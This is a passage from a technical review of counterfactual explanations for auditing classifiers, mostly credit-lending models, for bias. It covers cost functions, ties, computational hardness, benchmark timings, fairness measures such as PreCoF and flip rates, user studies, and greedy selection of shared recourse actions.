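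*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual with a common black-box model. Many of these would change the input more than necessary, so an exact solver would discard them.

Even an exact solver can find several equally good answers. Suppose the lender counted savings in full, so that the applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 10 was 10 short of the required 50. If cost is the total number of pounds added, then adding £10,000 to income, adding it to savings or splitting it between them would all cost the same. Khouna and colleagues note that ties arise particularly with this distance and with the one that counts only the largest change. In a case like this, the mathematical definition of an optimal explanation fixes only its cost, although *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations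 in Tree Ensembles* describes optimal explanations as fully specified by that definition. A solver that always chose the first tied feature in its list would recommend more income to every such applicant if income were listed first, and more savings if savings were.

When several counterfactuals tie, they all have the same cost, so the choice among them doesn't affect the average cost. But that choice can completely change a count of the features people need to change, or a grouping of people by their recommended changes.

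### The effect of the cost function

Which counterfactual has the lowest cost depends on how cost is defined. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) describes cost as highly specific to the domain and the use, but many implementations default to a standard mathematical distance, according to *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations* (2024). Such distances need a way to compare unlike features, such as a year in a job and £1,000 of savings. A popular solution, used by Wachter and colleagues, is to divide each change by how much the feature varies in the data. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) criticises the underlying assumption that the distribution of the training data is enough to make features comparable. A feature that varies widely between people may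 still be very hard for an individual to change.

This choice can reverse the result of an audit. Suppose a lender requires three years in the current job and savings of £6,000. The refused applicants in group A are all one year short, and those in group B are all £2,000 short. The auditor divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which could differ between two reference datasets:

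| Reference dataset | Deviation of job length | Deviation of savings | Cost for A | Cost for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 years | £5,000 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Second | 4 years | £4,000 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Group A appears to face the harder task with the first dataset, and group B with the second, although the lender's rule and the refused applicants are the same.

The choice of distance also affects how well a generator searches. When Pal and colleagues measured distance as the sum of all changes or as a straight line, the method of Wachter and colleagues ranked second to DASH at finding a counterfactual nearly as close as the closest one. When they counted only the largest change, PGD-bisect ranked second. An auditor who repeats a study with a different distance may therefore also change the size of the search error. An exact solver would remove that error, but A would still come out worse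 off with one reference dataset and B with the other, because each result is correct for the distance function used.

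## The computing cost of explaining a whole population

Ley and colleagues' stated reason for doubting aggregation was the amount of computation it would take. The bill is a simple product:

$$T = N \times k \times t \times V$$

The total search time is the number of cases multiplied by the number of counterfactuals per case, the average time per search and the number of model versions. If a lender refuses 10,000 applicants and each search takes 5 seconds, finding one counterfactual per applicant takes 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours. Repeating this for 20 versions of the model takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. For a single version, running the generator with five random seeds per applicant, to see whether the seed affects the result, would take nearly three days.

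### Why old explanations don't carry over to a new version

Reusing the counterfactuals from the previous version would avoid the last factor, but many stop working when the model changes. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) generated counterfactuals for small neural networks on four datasets and tested them on 200 altered versions of each network, including ones with new training samples, new random starting weights or a different architecture. On average, between 52% and 68% of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method still worked, depending on the dataset. Retraining on a resampled dataset altered predictions the most, but changed only about 5% of them. Counterfactuals close to the original input are fragile because they lie just across the decision boundary, so a small shift in the boundary can undo them.

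RobX, a method that looks for counterfactuals in more stable regions, kept at least 99.4% of them valid under every kind of model change. But on HELOC, a credit dataset, its counterfactuals were two to three times as far from the original inputs as those from Wachter and colleagues' method. RobX may suit an applicant who needs advice that will still hold next year, but it is a poor way to measure the least effort each person needs. A counterfactual that stays valid after a model update may no longer be the closest one, so an audit of that effort needs a new search for each version.

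### What determines the time per search

For a linear classifier, there is nothing to search. Pal and colleagues give a formula that covers three common distances. If an applicant is Δ points short and w holds the feature weights, the minimum cost is

$$\frac{\Delta}{\lVert w\rVert_*}$$

The denominator depends on how distance is measured. It is the largest weight if distance is the sum of all changes, the square root of the sum of the squared weights if it is straight-line distance, and the sum of the weights if only the largest change counts (ignoring minus signs throughout). For the lender's applicant, the formula gives 15 and 13.4 for the first two distances, as before, and 10 for the third, meaning £10,000 more of both income and savings. A computer can do this calculation for 10,000 people almost instantly.

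A single decision tree takes slightly more work. Each leaf covers a box of inputs that get the same decision, so the algorithm finds the nearest point in every approved box and keeps the closest. *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (2023) notes that a tree rarely has more than several hundred leaves.

In a forest, the applicant lands in one leaf of every tree, and the forest combines the trees' outputs into a decision. A hundred trees with 32 leaves each have 32¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, or about 10¹⁵⁰. Most combinations are impossible because their leaves require contradictory feature values, but the solver still has to find the counterfactual with the smallest change among the rest. This is NP-hard, as it is for neural networks.

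*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* collects results of this kind, and some of the hard cases look simple. Finding a counterfactual is easy for a single linear classifier but NP-complete for a group of linear classifiers that vote, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. It is also NP-complete for a single linear classifier if the counterfactual must pass a neural network's test of whether it is realistic. For a classifier that copies the decisions of the most similar past cases, the problem is NP-complete when distance is the sum of the changes to each feature and easy when distance is measured in a straight line, provided the features are continuous.

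In theory, even approximate answers are hard to compute. The same paper proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the optimum for neural networks with one hidden layer, forests or nearest-neighbour models. The optimum here is for Wachter and colleagues' combined objective, not for distance alone. The theorem is a worst-case result for models with yes-or-no features, so it doesn't predict how well a search will do on an ordinary credit model. DASH's results were often within 1% of the proven minimum, which suggests that ordinary models can be much easier to search.

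Amgoud and Cooper compared local and global counterfactuals for classifiers written as logical formulas over n yes-or-no features. Checking that a change reverses one person's decision takes time proportional to n. Checking that it is the closest such change is co-NP-complete, so no known method can confirm it quickly in every case, although a single closer counterfactual would refute it. Checking that a global counterfactual works for every input is also co-NP-complete.

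Finding either a global or a local counterfactual is NP-hard. With at most n calls, a SAT solver, which searches for values that satisfy a logical formula, can find either a global set of feature values that rules out the original decision or a local counterfactual that doesn't have to be the closest. The equal limit is only mildly encouraging because a global counterfactual may cover just one person. A complete description of one approved applicant counts as global under the paper's definition, since everyone who matches it is approved, even if nobody else matches it.

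### Measured times

Recent benchmarks give a better idea of t than worst-case theory does. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, timed three popular generators on 3,755 cases from 21 datasets. They used small neural networks and XGBoost models, which combine many trees built one after another. The table sets their results beside those of three other papers, with the resulting time for 10,000 cases:

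| Generator | Model | Data and hardware | Seconds per case | 10,000 cases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | Neural networks, two hidden layers of 32 units | 4 datasets, Apple M4 Pro | 0.006 | 1 minute | Kostrzewa and Zięba |
| DASH | Neural networks, 2 to 32 layers of 64 units | 4 datasets, CPU | 0.061 (median) | 10 minutes | Pal and colleagues |
| DiCE | Neural networks, hidden layers of 16 and 8 units | 21 datasets, Apple M1 Pro | 0.41 | 1.1 hours | Ignatiev and colleagues |
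| Wachter | Same networks | Same | 4.2 | 12 hours | Ignatiev and colleagues |
| Growing Spheres | Same networks | Same | 27.6 | 3.2 days | Ignatiev and colleagues |
| DiCE | XGBoost, 50 trees per class | Same | 0.48 | 1.3 hours | Ignatiev and colleagues |
| Growing Spheres | Same XGBoost models | Same | 5.5 | 15 hours | Ignatiev and colleagues |
| Wachter | Same XGBoost models | Same | 41.1 | 4.8 days | Ignatiev and colleagues |
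| Exact solver (CPCF) | Random forests, 100 trees | Adult income data, AMD EPYC 9654, 8 threads | 4.6 (median) | 13 hours | *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* |

Wachter and colleagues' method takes 0.006 seconds in one benchmark and 4.2 seconds in Ignatiev and colleagues', even though the latter used smaller networks. Ignatiev and colleagues ran the method once for every alternative class, which probably accounts for some of the gap. The rest presumably comes from the implementation, its settings and the hardware. Published times are therefore a poor guide to how long an auditor's own run will take. Times also vary widely between generators within a single benchmark. In *CEL*'s comparison on classification tasks, the slowest generator, CEGP, took about 40 times as long as the fastest, CCHVAE.

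Exact search on forests takes about the 5 seconds assumed at the start, but the time depends on the solver. On Spambase, a dataset of emails with 57 features, the constraint-programming solver CPCF took a median of 11.6 seconds, while an older mixed-integer solver took 61.9. Requiring realistic counterfactuals also adds time. It raised CPCF's median on the small Seeds dataset from 1.6 seconds to 18.5.

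The median time per case can badly understate the total computing time, which depends on the mean. Ignatiev and colleagues also tried to list every counterfactual that changed the fewest features, which an auditor might want to avoid choosing arbitrarily between ties. On the XGBoost models, the median case took 2.2 seconds, but 428 of the 3,755 cases (11%) hit the five-minute limit and used about two-thirds of the total computing time. Among the cases that finished, the number of tied counterfactuals ranged from one to 17,697.

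All of this concerns tabular data with at most a few dozen features. For time series, such as heart recordings, *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026) reports that evolutionary searches take minutes to hours per case. At ten minutes each, 10,000 cases would take about 69 days.

### Ways to reduce the bill

The 14 hours in the original example is one overnight run, which is little reason to abandon an audit. Computing time is a stronger objection when the time series are long, when the audit must list every tie, or when developers want to repeat the audit many times a day. Even then, there are several ways to reduce the computing time.

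**Sampling** is the simplest option. If costs within each group have a standard deviation of 1.0, explaining 400 people from each of two groups measures the gap between their average costs to within about 0.14 at 95% confidence. At 5 seconds per explanation, this takes 67 minutes, or 22 hours for 20 versions. Sampling loses precision and may miss small subgroups. A sensible compromise would be to run a fast heuristic on everyone and an exact solver on the 800 sampled people. Comparing the two sets of results for those 800 would show how much the heuristic overestimates costs in each group.

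Stopping slow searches early is a worse way to save time. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's tests, the APΔS method returned nothing for 9.6% of the breast cancer cases, always because it reached a 30-second limit. Dropping slow cases can bias the average, just as dropping other failed searches can.

Running searches in parallel doesn't reduce accuracy, since each person's search is independent. Twenty similar computers could finish the 11.6 days of work in 14 hours, with the same total computation. But this doesn't help if access to the model is the bottleneck. Kostrzewa and Zięba allowed Growing Spheres up to 200 rounds of 100 samples for its first search, or 20,000 queries per person. For 10,000 people, that could mean 200 million queries, which a company may be unwilling to answer for an outside auditor.

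**Training a generator once** moves most of the computation to the start. The generator is a neural network that learns to produce counterfactuals, so each new case needs only a quick calculation. *AVCG* (2026) reports about 0.001 seconds per case, compared with 0.04 for an iterative method on the Adult data. *DiCoFlex* (2025) produces several counterfactuals at once, which also reduces the time added by a larger k. If training takes an hour and saves 5 seconds per case, the time saved equals the training time after 720 cases. A new model version may require retraining the generator, so the saving has to be worked out for each version.

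Trained generators are faster than methods that search case by case, but they usually find more distant counterfactuals. In *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), the trained generator CounterNet was the fastest method, but Wachter and colleagues' search found the closest counterfactuals on every dataset. *PAR* (2026) reports that its trained generator is much faster than most rivals, but some methods that optimise each case separately succeed slightly more often, and one of them, LiCE, can find closer counterfactuals. PAR's counterfactuals survived changes to the model better than LiCE's did, which is useful for applicants but doesn't help an auditor estimate the smallest changes needed to alter the model's decisions. A trained generator could also be less accurate for groups that were rare in its training data, and so produce a false gap between groups.

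**Solving an easier problem** can also reduce the computation. Ignatiev and colleagues propose explanations that ignore distance. Each one gives a set of feature changes, all of them necessary, and lists the other features that must stay fixed to guarantee the new decision. They computed one for each of the 3,755 cases, in an average of 2.1 seconds for XGBoost and 0.3 seconds for the neural networks. Such an explanation covers every input that meets its conditions, so it gives more information about the model than a single counterfactual does. But it doesn't give a minimum distance to average, and for the neural networks the median explanation had to hold 17 features fixed, so few other applicants are likely to meet its conditions.

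### Whether a global explanation is easier to compute

Searching for one explanation of the whole model avoids multiplying by N, but the single problem may be harder. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, compared the two for several kinds of explanation. They didn't study the search for closest counterfactuals. One of their questions asks for the smallest set of features that settles the decision, so that changing all the others makes no difference. The local version concerns one person's decision, and the global version needs a single set of features that works for every input:

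| Model | Smallest set for one input | Smallest set for every input |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |

"Polynomial time" means an efficient algorithm exists. Computer scientists believe that none exists for the other classes, and that Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are harder than coNP-complete ones. The global problem is therefore harder than the local one for linear classifiers, but easier for trees and neural networks.

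Explaining the whole model can be easier than explaining a single decision, because a decision may have exponentially many minimal sets of features, while Bassan and colleagues proved that the model has only one. An algorithm can start with all the features and discard any it doesn't need, in any order, and it will always end with the same set. That set contains exactly the features that can reverse some input's decision when changed alone, so an auditor can use it to tell whether the model uses sex or race.

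Linear classifiers are difficult here because a feature can have a nonzero weight and still never change a decision. Suppose a lender awards whole points for a series of yes-or-no answers, adds half a point for members of one group and approves anyone with at least 50. The half point never changes a decision, because it can raise a total of 49 only to 49.5. In general, finding out whether a weight matters requires working out which totals the other features can reach, which is hard when there are many features.

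Whether the local or the global problem is harder also depends on the question. For a neural network, it is easy to check whether changing one feature can reverse a particular person's decision, but coNP-complete to check whether it can do so for everyone. Calculating the share of inputs that keep their decision when some features are fixed is equally hard locally and globally for all three types of model. The amount of computation alone therefore doesn't favour either route, especially as choosing a small global summary can be hard in itself and Ley and colleagues had to speed up AReS before comparing it with their own method.

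For an auditor who has the decision tree itself and wants to know whether it uses sex, checking the tree directly is better than aggregating counterfactuals. For each pair of leaves with different decisions, the auditor can check whether two applicants who differ only in sex could fall into the two leaves. A tree with 500 leaves has at most 124,750 pairs, and checking them all gives a definite answer, which 10,000 closest counterfactuals might not.

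## Averaging costs and counting changed features

An auditor with a counterfactual for each of 10,000 refused applicants has to summarize them before a person can make sense of them. The simplest ways are to average the costs, average the changes, or count how often each feature changes. The examples in this section are invented and assume that every counterfactual is exact, so any error comes from the summary and not from the search for counterfactuals.

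### Average cost per group

Fragkathoulas and colleagues write burden, the average cost for a group G, as

$$\text{Burden}(G)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G} d(x_i,x'_i)$$

where G contains either everyone the model refused or only those it refused wrongly. CERTIFAI, an auditing tool that Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023) describe in *PreCoF*, scores each person by the inverse of this distance. If women have a lower average score than men, the auditor can use that as evidence that the model treats women unfairly.

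In Ley and colleagues' decision tree, the group with the stricter rule had the lower average cost. The same can happen with a simple income threshold. Suppose a lender approves men who earn at least £40,000 and women who earn at least £44,000, and each extra £1,000 of income has a cost of 1. If the refused women earn £42,000 on average and the refused men earn £35,000, the average cost is 2 for women and 5 for men. Comparing these averages would make the lender appear to favour women, even though its rule is stricter for them.

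An auditor who can query the model can separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the applicants by applying the women's rule to the refused men. Their average cost would rise from 5 to 9, so the gap between women and men splits into two parts:

$$2-5=(2-9)+(9-5)=-7+4$$

The −7 reflects the refused women's higher incomes, and the +4 is the extra income the lender demands from women. This calculation is possible because the lender's model takes sex as an input. If the model used a proxy such as occupation instead of sex, changing the recorded sex would have no effect, and the auditor would have to decide which other features to change with it.

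Average cost can even fall when a rule becomes stricter. Suppose one woman earns 30 and nine others earn 42. With a threshold of 40, the lender refuses only the first, and the average cost among refused women is 10. With a threshold of 44, the lender refuses all ten, but the average cost falls to 3.2 because the nine newly refused women are each only 2 short of the threshold.

Fragkathoulas and colleagues also describe the normalized accuracy weighted burden, which avoids this problem. It adds up the costs for the people the model wrongly refused, then divides by the number of features and by the number of people in the group who deserved approval, including those who got it. If all ten women would have repaid their loans, the measure rises from 1.0 to 3.2 with the stricter threshold.

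However, a lender usually doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The measure also combines two different problems, because it multiplies the share of deserving people who are refused by their average cost per feature. Refusing 10% of deserving people at an average cost of 4 gives the same result as refusing 40% at an average cost of 1.

### Average change per feature

Averaging the changes themselves can hide what the people in a group have to do, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model approves only people who work 30 to 50 hours a week. Half the refused applicants work 25 hours and need 5 more, and the other half work 55 and need 5 fewer. The average change is zero, even though every refused applicant has to change their hours. Zero would be the right change for someone who works the group's average of 40 hours, but the model would already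 approve that person.

Reporting increases and decreases separately solves this problem, because it shows that 50% of applicants need 5 more hours and 50% need 5 fewer. Averaging only the sizes of the changes would give 5 hours, which is the right amount but leaves out the direction.

### Counting changed features with PreCoF

A count based on the lowest-cost counterfactuals can miss a protected attribute entirely, because they may leave it unchanged even when the model uses it. In the earlier lender example, the income threshold is 40 for men and 44 for women. Suppose that changing sex costs 5 and raising income costs 1 per unit. A woman earning 42 can reach her threshold at a cost of 2, which is less than the cost of changing sex. For a woman earning 35, raising her income to 44 costs 9, while changing sex and raising her income to 40 costs 10.

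The same is true at every income below 44, so the auditor would never find a counterfactual that changes sex, however many refused women they examined. CERTIFAI's test for individuals would miss the problem too, because it checks whether the distance shrinks when the search is also allowed to change the protected attribute.

Goethals and colleagues avoided this with PreCoF, which changes one attribute at a time and checks whether that alone reverses the decision, however large the change, instead of looking for the closest counterfactual. The first of its two parts looks for explicit bias, meaning direct use of a sensitive attribute, by changing only that attribute for each refused person. In the lender example, this would reverse the decision for every refused woman who earns at least 40. But if all the refused women earned less than 40, changing sex alone would help none of them, and the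 test would miss the stricter rule.

To find implicit bias, Goethals and colleagues retrained the model without the sensitive attribute. They then tried standard values for each remaining attribute, such as the deciles of a numerical one. If CoF(j, G) is the share of refused people in group G whose decision reverses when only attribute j changes, the measure is

$$\text{PreCoF}(j)=\text{CoF}(j,\text{protected})-\text{CoF}(j,\text{unprotected})$$

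Their toy example has ten students and a rule that predicts failure for anyone who attends School 2 or has a low IQ. The rule fails four girls, all with a high IQ and at School 2, so changing school would pass all four. It also fails three boys, but changing school would pass only one. School scores 1 − 1/3, or 2/3. Hobby scores zero because the rule doesn't use it, even though it is the attribute most strongly correlated with sex. One of the boys has a low IQ and attends School 2, so no single change would pass him and he doesn't add to any attribute's count.

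Goethals and colleagues applied both tests to random forests trained on five datasets:

| Dataset | Decisions reversed by changing only the sensitive attribute | Top attribute after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 13 women, 1 man | Marital status |
| Juvenile reoffending in Catalonia | 7 foreigners, 0 locals | National group |
| Student performance | 3 boys, 0 girls | School |
| Passing the bar exam | 45 non-white students, 3 white students | Law school entrance exam score |
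| Violent crime in US communities | None | Share of children born to parents who never married |

In the student data, the two tests gave opposite results. Changing sex alone helped only boys, but the model's use of school put girls at a disadvantage because more of them attended the school with lower average scores. Removing sex from the model widened the gap in favourable predictions in boys' favour from 4.3 to 11.5 percentage points. An average cost would not have shown that school was the reason.

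The Catalonia result was also useful. National group was an obvious proxy for being foreign, and after Goethals and colleagues removed it too, the model predicted that 78.0% of locals and 77.2% of foreigners would not reoffend.

The counts depend on how close people are to the decision boundary as well as on how the model uses each feature. In the bar exam data, nearly every attribute appeared more often in white students' explanations, because the white students predicted to fail were closer to the boundary and more often needed only one change. A feature can therefore look more important for one group only because that group's members with unfavorable predictions are closer to the boundary. The implicit test's results also apply to the retrained model, which may behave differently from a deployed model that still uses the sensitive attribute.

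The approval threshold also matters. In a test on bank customers, Goethals and colleagues trained a decision tree in which a proxy for gender had a large effect on the score. At a threshold of 0.5 the proxy reversed no decisions, so PreCoF didn't report it, but at 0.7 or 0.8 it was the top attribute. This behavior is reasonable for a measure of decisions, but a lender who moves the threshold should repeat the audit.

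### Counting changes in predicted group

A model that never receives sex or race can still favour characteristics that are more common in one group. To detect this, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, trained a second classifier to predict a person's group from the other features. They used DiCE to generate 100 counterfactuals for each refused person and counted how many were "counterfactual flips", meaning that the second classifier assigned them to the other group. They measured bias as the difference between the two groups' average flip rates.

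With a genetic search on the Adult data, the second classifier usually classified women's counterfactuals as men but rarely classified men's as women. The difference between women and men was 67 to 74 percentage points across all seven ordinary models. On the crime data, the difference between racial groups was 70 to 82 points.

In some cases, the results depended heavily on the generator. For a model trained to reduce bias on the Adult data, the difference was 8.0 points with the genetic search but 53.9 when the counterfactuals had to be real people from the dataset. For logistic regression on a version of the data without the features most correlated with sensitive attributes, the genetic search gave the larger difference, 40.0 points compared with 8.4.

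Flip rates can differ greatly between two groups even when the model applies the same rule to both. Suppose a lender requires an income of 40 from everybody, and the second classifier predicts "man" for anyone who earns more than 38. A woman who earns 35 and a man who earns 39 both need to reach 40, but only her counterfactual flips, because his income is already above 38. For applicants like these, the flip rate would be 100% for women and 0% for men. This result would still be a reason to ask whether the income requirement is justified, since the requirement puts women at a disadvantage.

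Flip rates also ignore how far each counterfactual is from the person. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues acknowledge this in *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023) and propose ranking each person's counterfactuals, partly by distance, and weighting the one at rank p by 1/log₂(p + 1). Their score is the share of the total weight on counterfactuals that don't flip. For a person with two counterfactuals, the score is 0.39 if only the first flips and 0.61 if only the second does, although the flip rate is 50% in both cases.

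### Keeping more of the explanations

Many of these problems arise because the summary omits information that the local explanations may still contain. For the lender with separate thresholds, the nearest counterfactual has an income of 44 for every refused woman and 40 for every refused man. An auditor who listed those incomes by group would see both thresholds immediately, even though no counterfactual changes sex. With more features, the counterfactuals would be spread along the boundary, so the auditor would have to compare men and women who are alike in other respects.

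The distribution of costs also gives more information than the average. A group in which everyone has a cost of 3 has the same average as one in which half have a cost of 1 and half a cost of 5. An auditor would want to know about the people with a cost of 5.

Signed changes can help identify proxies because they include the direction of each change, which a count of changed features omits. Cornacchia and colleagues measured the correlation between each feature's change and the change in the predicted probability of belonging to the privileged group. On the reduced Adult data, an increase in working hours tended to move the prediction towards "man", and a change to clerical work tended to move it towards "woman".

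None of this corrects search errors or an arbitrary choice between tied counterfactuals.

### Comparing explanations before averaging

A model may give two similar applicants the same decision while relying on different features for each. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, try to detect this by comparing explanations in pairs and averaging only the differences. They match each person with the real person in the other group who has the most similar financial features and the same true outcome. They call this match a counterfactual, but the two people may receive the same decision, so the match isn't a recourse.

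The explanations come from integrated gradients, a method that divides the difference between a person's score and a baseline score into contributions from each feature. Popoola and Sheppard use the same baseline for both people and scale each list of contributions to length one, so that only the proportions matter. The score for the pair is half the distance between the two lists. If θ is the angle between them, this gives

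$$\text{score}=\sin(\theta/2)$$

The score is 0 if the contributions are in the same proportions and 1 if they are exactly opposite. It can't be negative, so differences in opposite directions don't cancel out in the average.

On German Credit, a standard neural network and five models built with existing fairness methods had average scores of 0.54 to 0.56, or angles of about 65 to 68 degrees. Depending on the model, 68% to 92% of people received the same decision as their match but a substantially different explanation. Popoola and Sheppard also trained a model with a penalty for inconsistent explanations, which reduced the average score to 0.21 and the share of people affected to 17%. The training directly minimised the square of the score, so some improvement was to be expected.

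This approach would detect the lender's separate thresholds for men and women. Suppose the baseline is a woman who earns 40. For a woman who earns 42, income contributes 2 and sex contributes nothing. For a man who earns 42, income contributes 2 and sex contributes 4, because the lender's threshold is 4 lower for men. The angle between the two explanations is 63 degrees, and the score is 0.53.

The method can also give a high score to a model that ignores sex. The lender in the earlier example adds income to half of savings. Against a baseline with an income of 40 and savings of 20, a woman with an income of 44 and savings of 20 has contributions of 4 from income and 0 from savings. A man with an income of 42 and savings of 24 has contributions of 2 from each. Both applicants total 54 under the same rule, but the pair's score is 0.38.

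Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that differences between the two people can produce a score above zero, but write that the quality of the match limits this effect. Scaling the explanations weakens that limit. If both applicants in the example were ten times closer to the baseline, they would also be ten times more alike, yet the score would still be 0.38. Auditors could check for this by matching people within the same group. If those pairs also scored about 0.55, a score of 0.55 between groups would be poor evidence of unequal treatment.

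### Whether people can detect bias from averages

Even an accurate summary is of little use if people misread it. Rawal and Lakkaraju ran user studies comparing AReS summaries with averaged AR-LIME recourses. Participants were asked whether the model was biased against a racial group and could answer "yes", "no" or "hard to determine". They then described any bias in their own words, and two evaluators judged whether the description was correct.

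The first study used the hand-built model, which made bail decisions and required twice as many changes from defendants who were not Caucasian. It had 21 participants, but Rawal and Lakkaraju excluded one whose answer the evaluators disagreed about. For a follow-up with 36 other people, they introduced racial biases into a neural network and a logistic regression by trial and error. The follow-up's percentages are consistent with nine people in each condition:

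| Model | Detected bias: AReS | Detected bias: averages | Described it correctly: AReS | Described it correctly: averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built rules | 90% | 20% | 70% | 0% |
| Neural network | 88.9% | 44.4% | 55.6% | 11.1% |
| Logistic regression | 88.9% | 88.9% | 66.7% | 44.4% |

In the first study, 80% of the people who saw averages said it was hard to tell whether the model was biased, so most of them were uncertain rather than falsely reassured.

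The samples were small, but the first result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two types of summary were equally good, a difference in detection at least that large would occur about 0.5% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which is suitable for small samples. For the neural network, the figure is 13%, so that result is much weaker evidence.

The hand-built model had the same form as an AReS summary, so AReS recovered it exactly, and participants in that group were effectively reading the model itself. The neural network gave a weaker result but was a fairer test.

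Rawal and Lakkaraju reported that averaging AR-LIME's recourses for the hand-built model produced "incorrect summaries which are misleading". AR-LIME's uneven quality also makes this result harder to interpret, because they didn't report how many of the individual recourses worked.

Accurate recourses might have revealed the planted bias even after averaging. In the hand-built model, some Caucasian defendants needed only a job and others only a change in the drugs feature. Defendants who were not Caucasian might need both a job and property, or changes in both drugs and rent payments. If each group were split evenly between its two situations, two features would each change for 50% of Caucasian defendants, and four features would each change for 50% of the others. These frequencies add up to one change per person in the first group and two in the second, which is the bias that Rawal and Lakkaraju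 planted.

The equal detection rates for logistic regression fit this explanation, since its individual recourses needed no approximation. But a linear model also applies the same weights to everyone, which makes its recourses easier to average. The experiment can't separate these two reasons. That would require showing people averages of exact recourses for a nonlinear model and comparing their answers with those of people who saw the full distribution or a set of rules.

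## Clustering explanations and selecting representatives

An auditor can cut a long list of explanations down to a handful that applicants could follow. One way is to group similar applicants, or applicants who need similar changes, and take one explanation from each group. Another is to pool all the local counterfactuals and pick the few that work for the most people. Both methods keep each explanation whole, so opposite changes don't cancel out as they do in an average. But both usually assume that some of the best explanations for individuals are also good explanations for many people, which may not be true.

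### The best shared change may be missing from the pool

Suppose a lender's model gives double weight to income for salaried applicants and double weight to debt for self-employed ones. An applicant can raise income by i steps and reduce debt by d steps, and each step counts as one unit of effort. Applicant 1 is salaried, so the model approves her if 2i + d is at least 6. Applicant 2 is self-employed and needs i + 2d to be at least 6.

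| Action (income, debt) | Total for applicant 1 | Total for applicant 2 | Works for | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), cheapest for applicant 1 | 6 | 3 | Applicant 1 | 3 |
| (0, 3), cheapest for applicant 2 | 3 | 6 | Applicant 2 | 3 |
| (1.5, 1.5), the average | 4.5 | 4.5 | Neither | 3 |
| (2, 2) | 6 | 6 | Both | 4 |

Any action that works for both must cost at least 4, because adding the two conditions gives 3(i + d) ≥ 12. So (2, 2) is the best single action for the pair, although it is not the lowest-cost action for either of them. An auditor who picked only from exact local counterfactuals would miss it and report that a single action can help only half of these applicants.

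*GLANCE* (Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument with a diagram of two refused people and a decision boundary. The best shared action in the diagram is a compromise between the two local ones. The paper concludes that choosing a small subset of local actions can give a poor global explanation even when every local action is optimal.

The loss can be much larger than half. Suppose there are ten applicants and ten features, and the model gives each applicant double weight on a different feature and requires 22 points. The smallest change for each applicant is 11 steps in their own feature, which gives everyone else only 11 points. The best choice from the pool therefore covers 10% of the applicants. Two steps in every feature would cover all ten, but that takes 20 steps instead of 11.

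Exact search is valuable for measuring the least effort people need, but it doesn't help find shared actions. If a generator had overshot by a third and returned (2, 2) for applicant 1, it would have given a worse estimate of her minimum effort but a better candidate for the shared action. An auditor who wants both probably needs one pool of exact counterfactuals for measuring effort and a more varied pool for finding shared actions.

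The result also depends on how many actions the auditor can report. With two, (3, 0) and (0, 3) together cover both applicants at an average cost of 3, so no compromise is necessary.

Linear models are an exception. *A Two-Stage Algorithm for Cost-Efficient Multi-instance Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt and Gregoriades, 2024) proves that if a classifier is linear and everyone's smallest sufficient change points in the same direction, one shared change as large as the largest individual change works for all of them. Suppose the lender gave income double weight for everybody, and two applicants needed totals of 6 and 8. Their smallest sufficient changes would be (3, 0) and (4, 0). The change (4, 0) would work for both applicants, but the average, (3.5, 0), would not be enough for the second.

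Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, use the local counterfactuals less directly. Their method generates one for each member of a group and identifies the features that change most often. It then takes values for those features from people with the desired outcome, substitutes them into every member's record and keeps the combination that gives the most members that outcome. In the lender's case, it could find a combination of income and debt that would get both applicants approved, provided it selected both features and some approved person had suitable values.

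Even the best shared action can omit information an auditor wants. From the local explanations (3, 0) and (0, 3), it is fairly easy to guess that the model weighs income and debt differently for salaried and self-employed people, but the shared action (2, 2) gives no hint of this. The shared action shows a developer what works for most people, and the local explanations should be kept for questions about the model's rule.

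### Choosing a few actions from a list

Even if the pool contains good shared actions, picking the best few is hard because their coverage overlaps. The two actions that work for the most people may work for nearly the same people, so the auditor has to judge combinations. A computer can check all 3.9 million ways of choosing four actions from 100, but not the about 2.6 × 10²³ ways of choosing ten from 1,000.

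This is a version of the maximum coverage problem, where the task is to choose k sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. Here the elements are refused applicants, and each action corresponds to the set of applicants it works for. Any maximum coverage problem can be written this way, so an efficient algorithm that always found the best k actions would also solve maximum coverage, which is NP-hard. Kavouras and colleagues proved that choosing actions remains NP-hard even if the auditor has the complete list of actions, knows whom each one works for and ignores cost.

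The usual shortcut is greedy selection, which repeatedly adds the action that works for the most people not yet covered. It can miss the best combination. Suppose action A works for applicants 1, 2 and 3, action B for 4, 5 and 6, and action C for 2, 3, 4 and 5. If only two actions can be chosen, greedy selection takes C first and ends up covering five of the six applicants, while A and B would have covered all six.

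The mistakes have a limit, however. Let OPT be the number of people that the best k actions on the list would cover. At any stage, those k actions together cover at least OPT minus the number already covered, so at least one of them would close 1/k of the remaining gap. Greedy selection does at least as well at each step. After k steps, the coverage c satisfies

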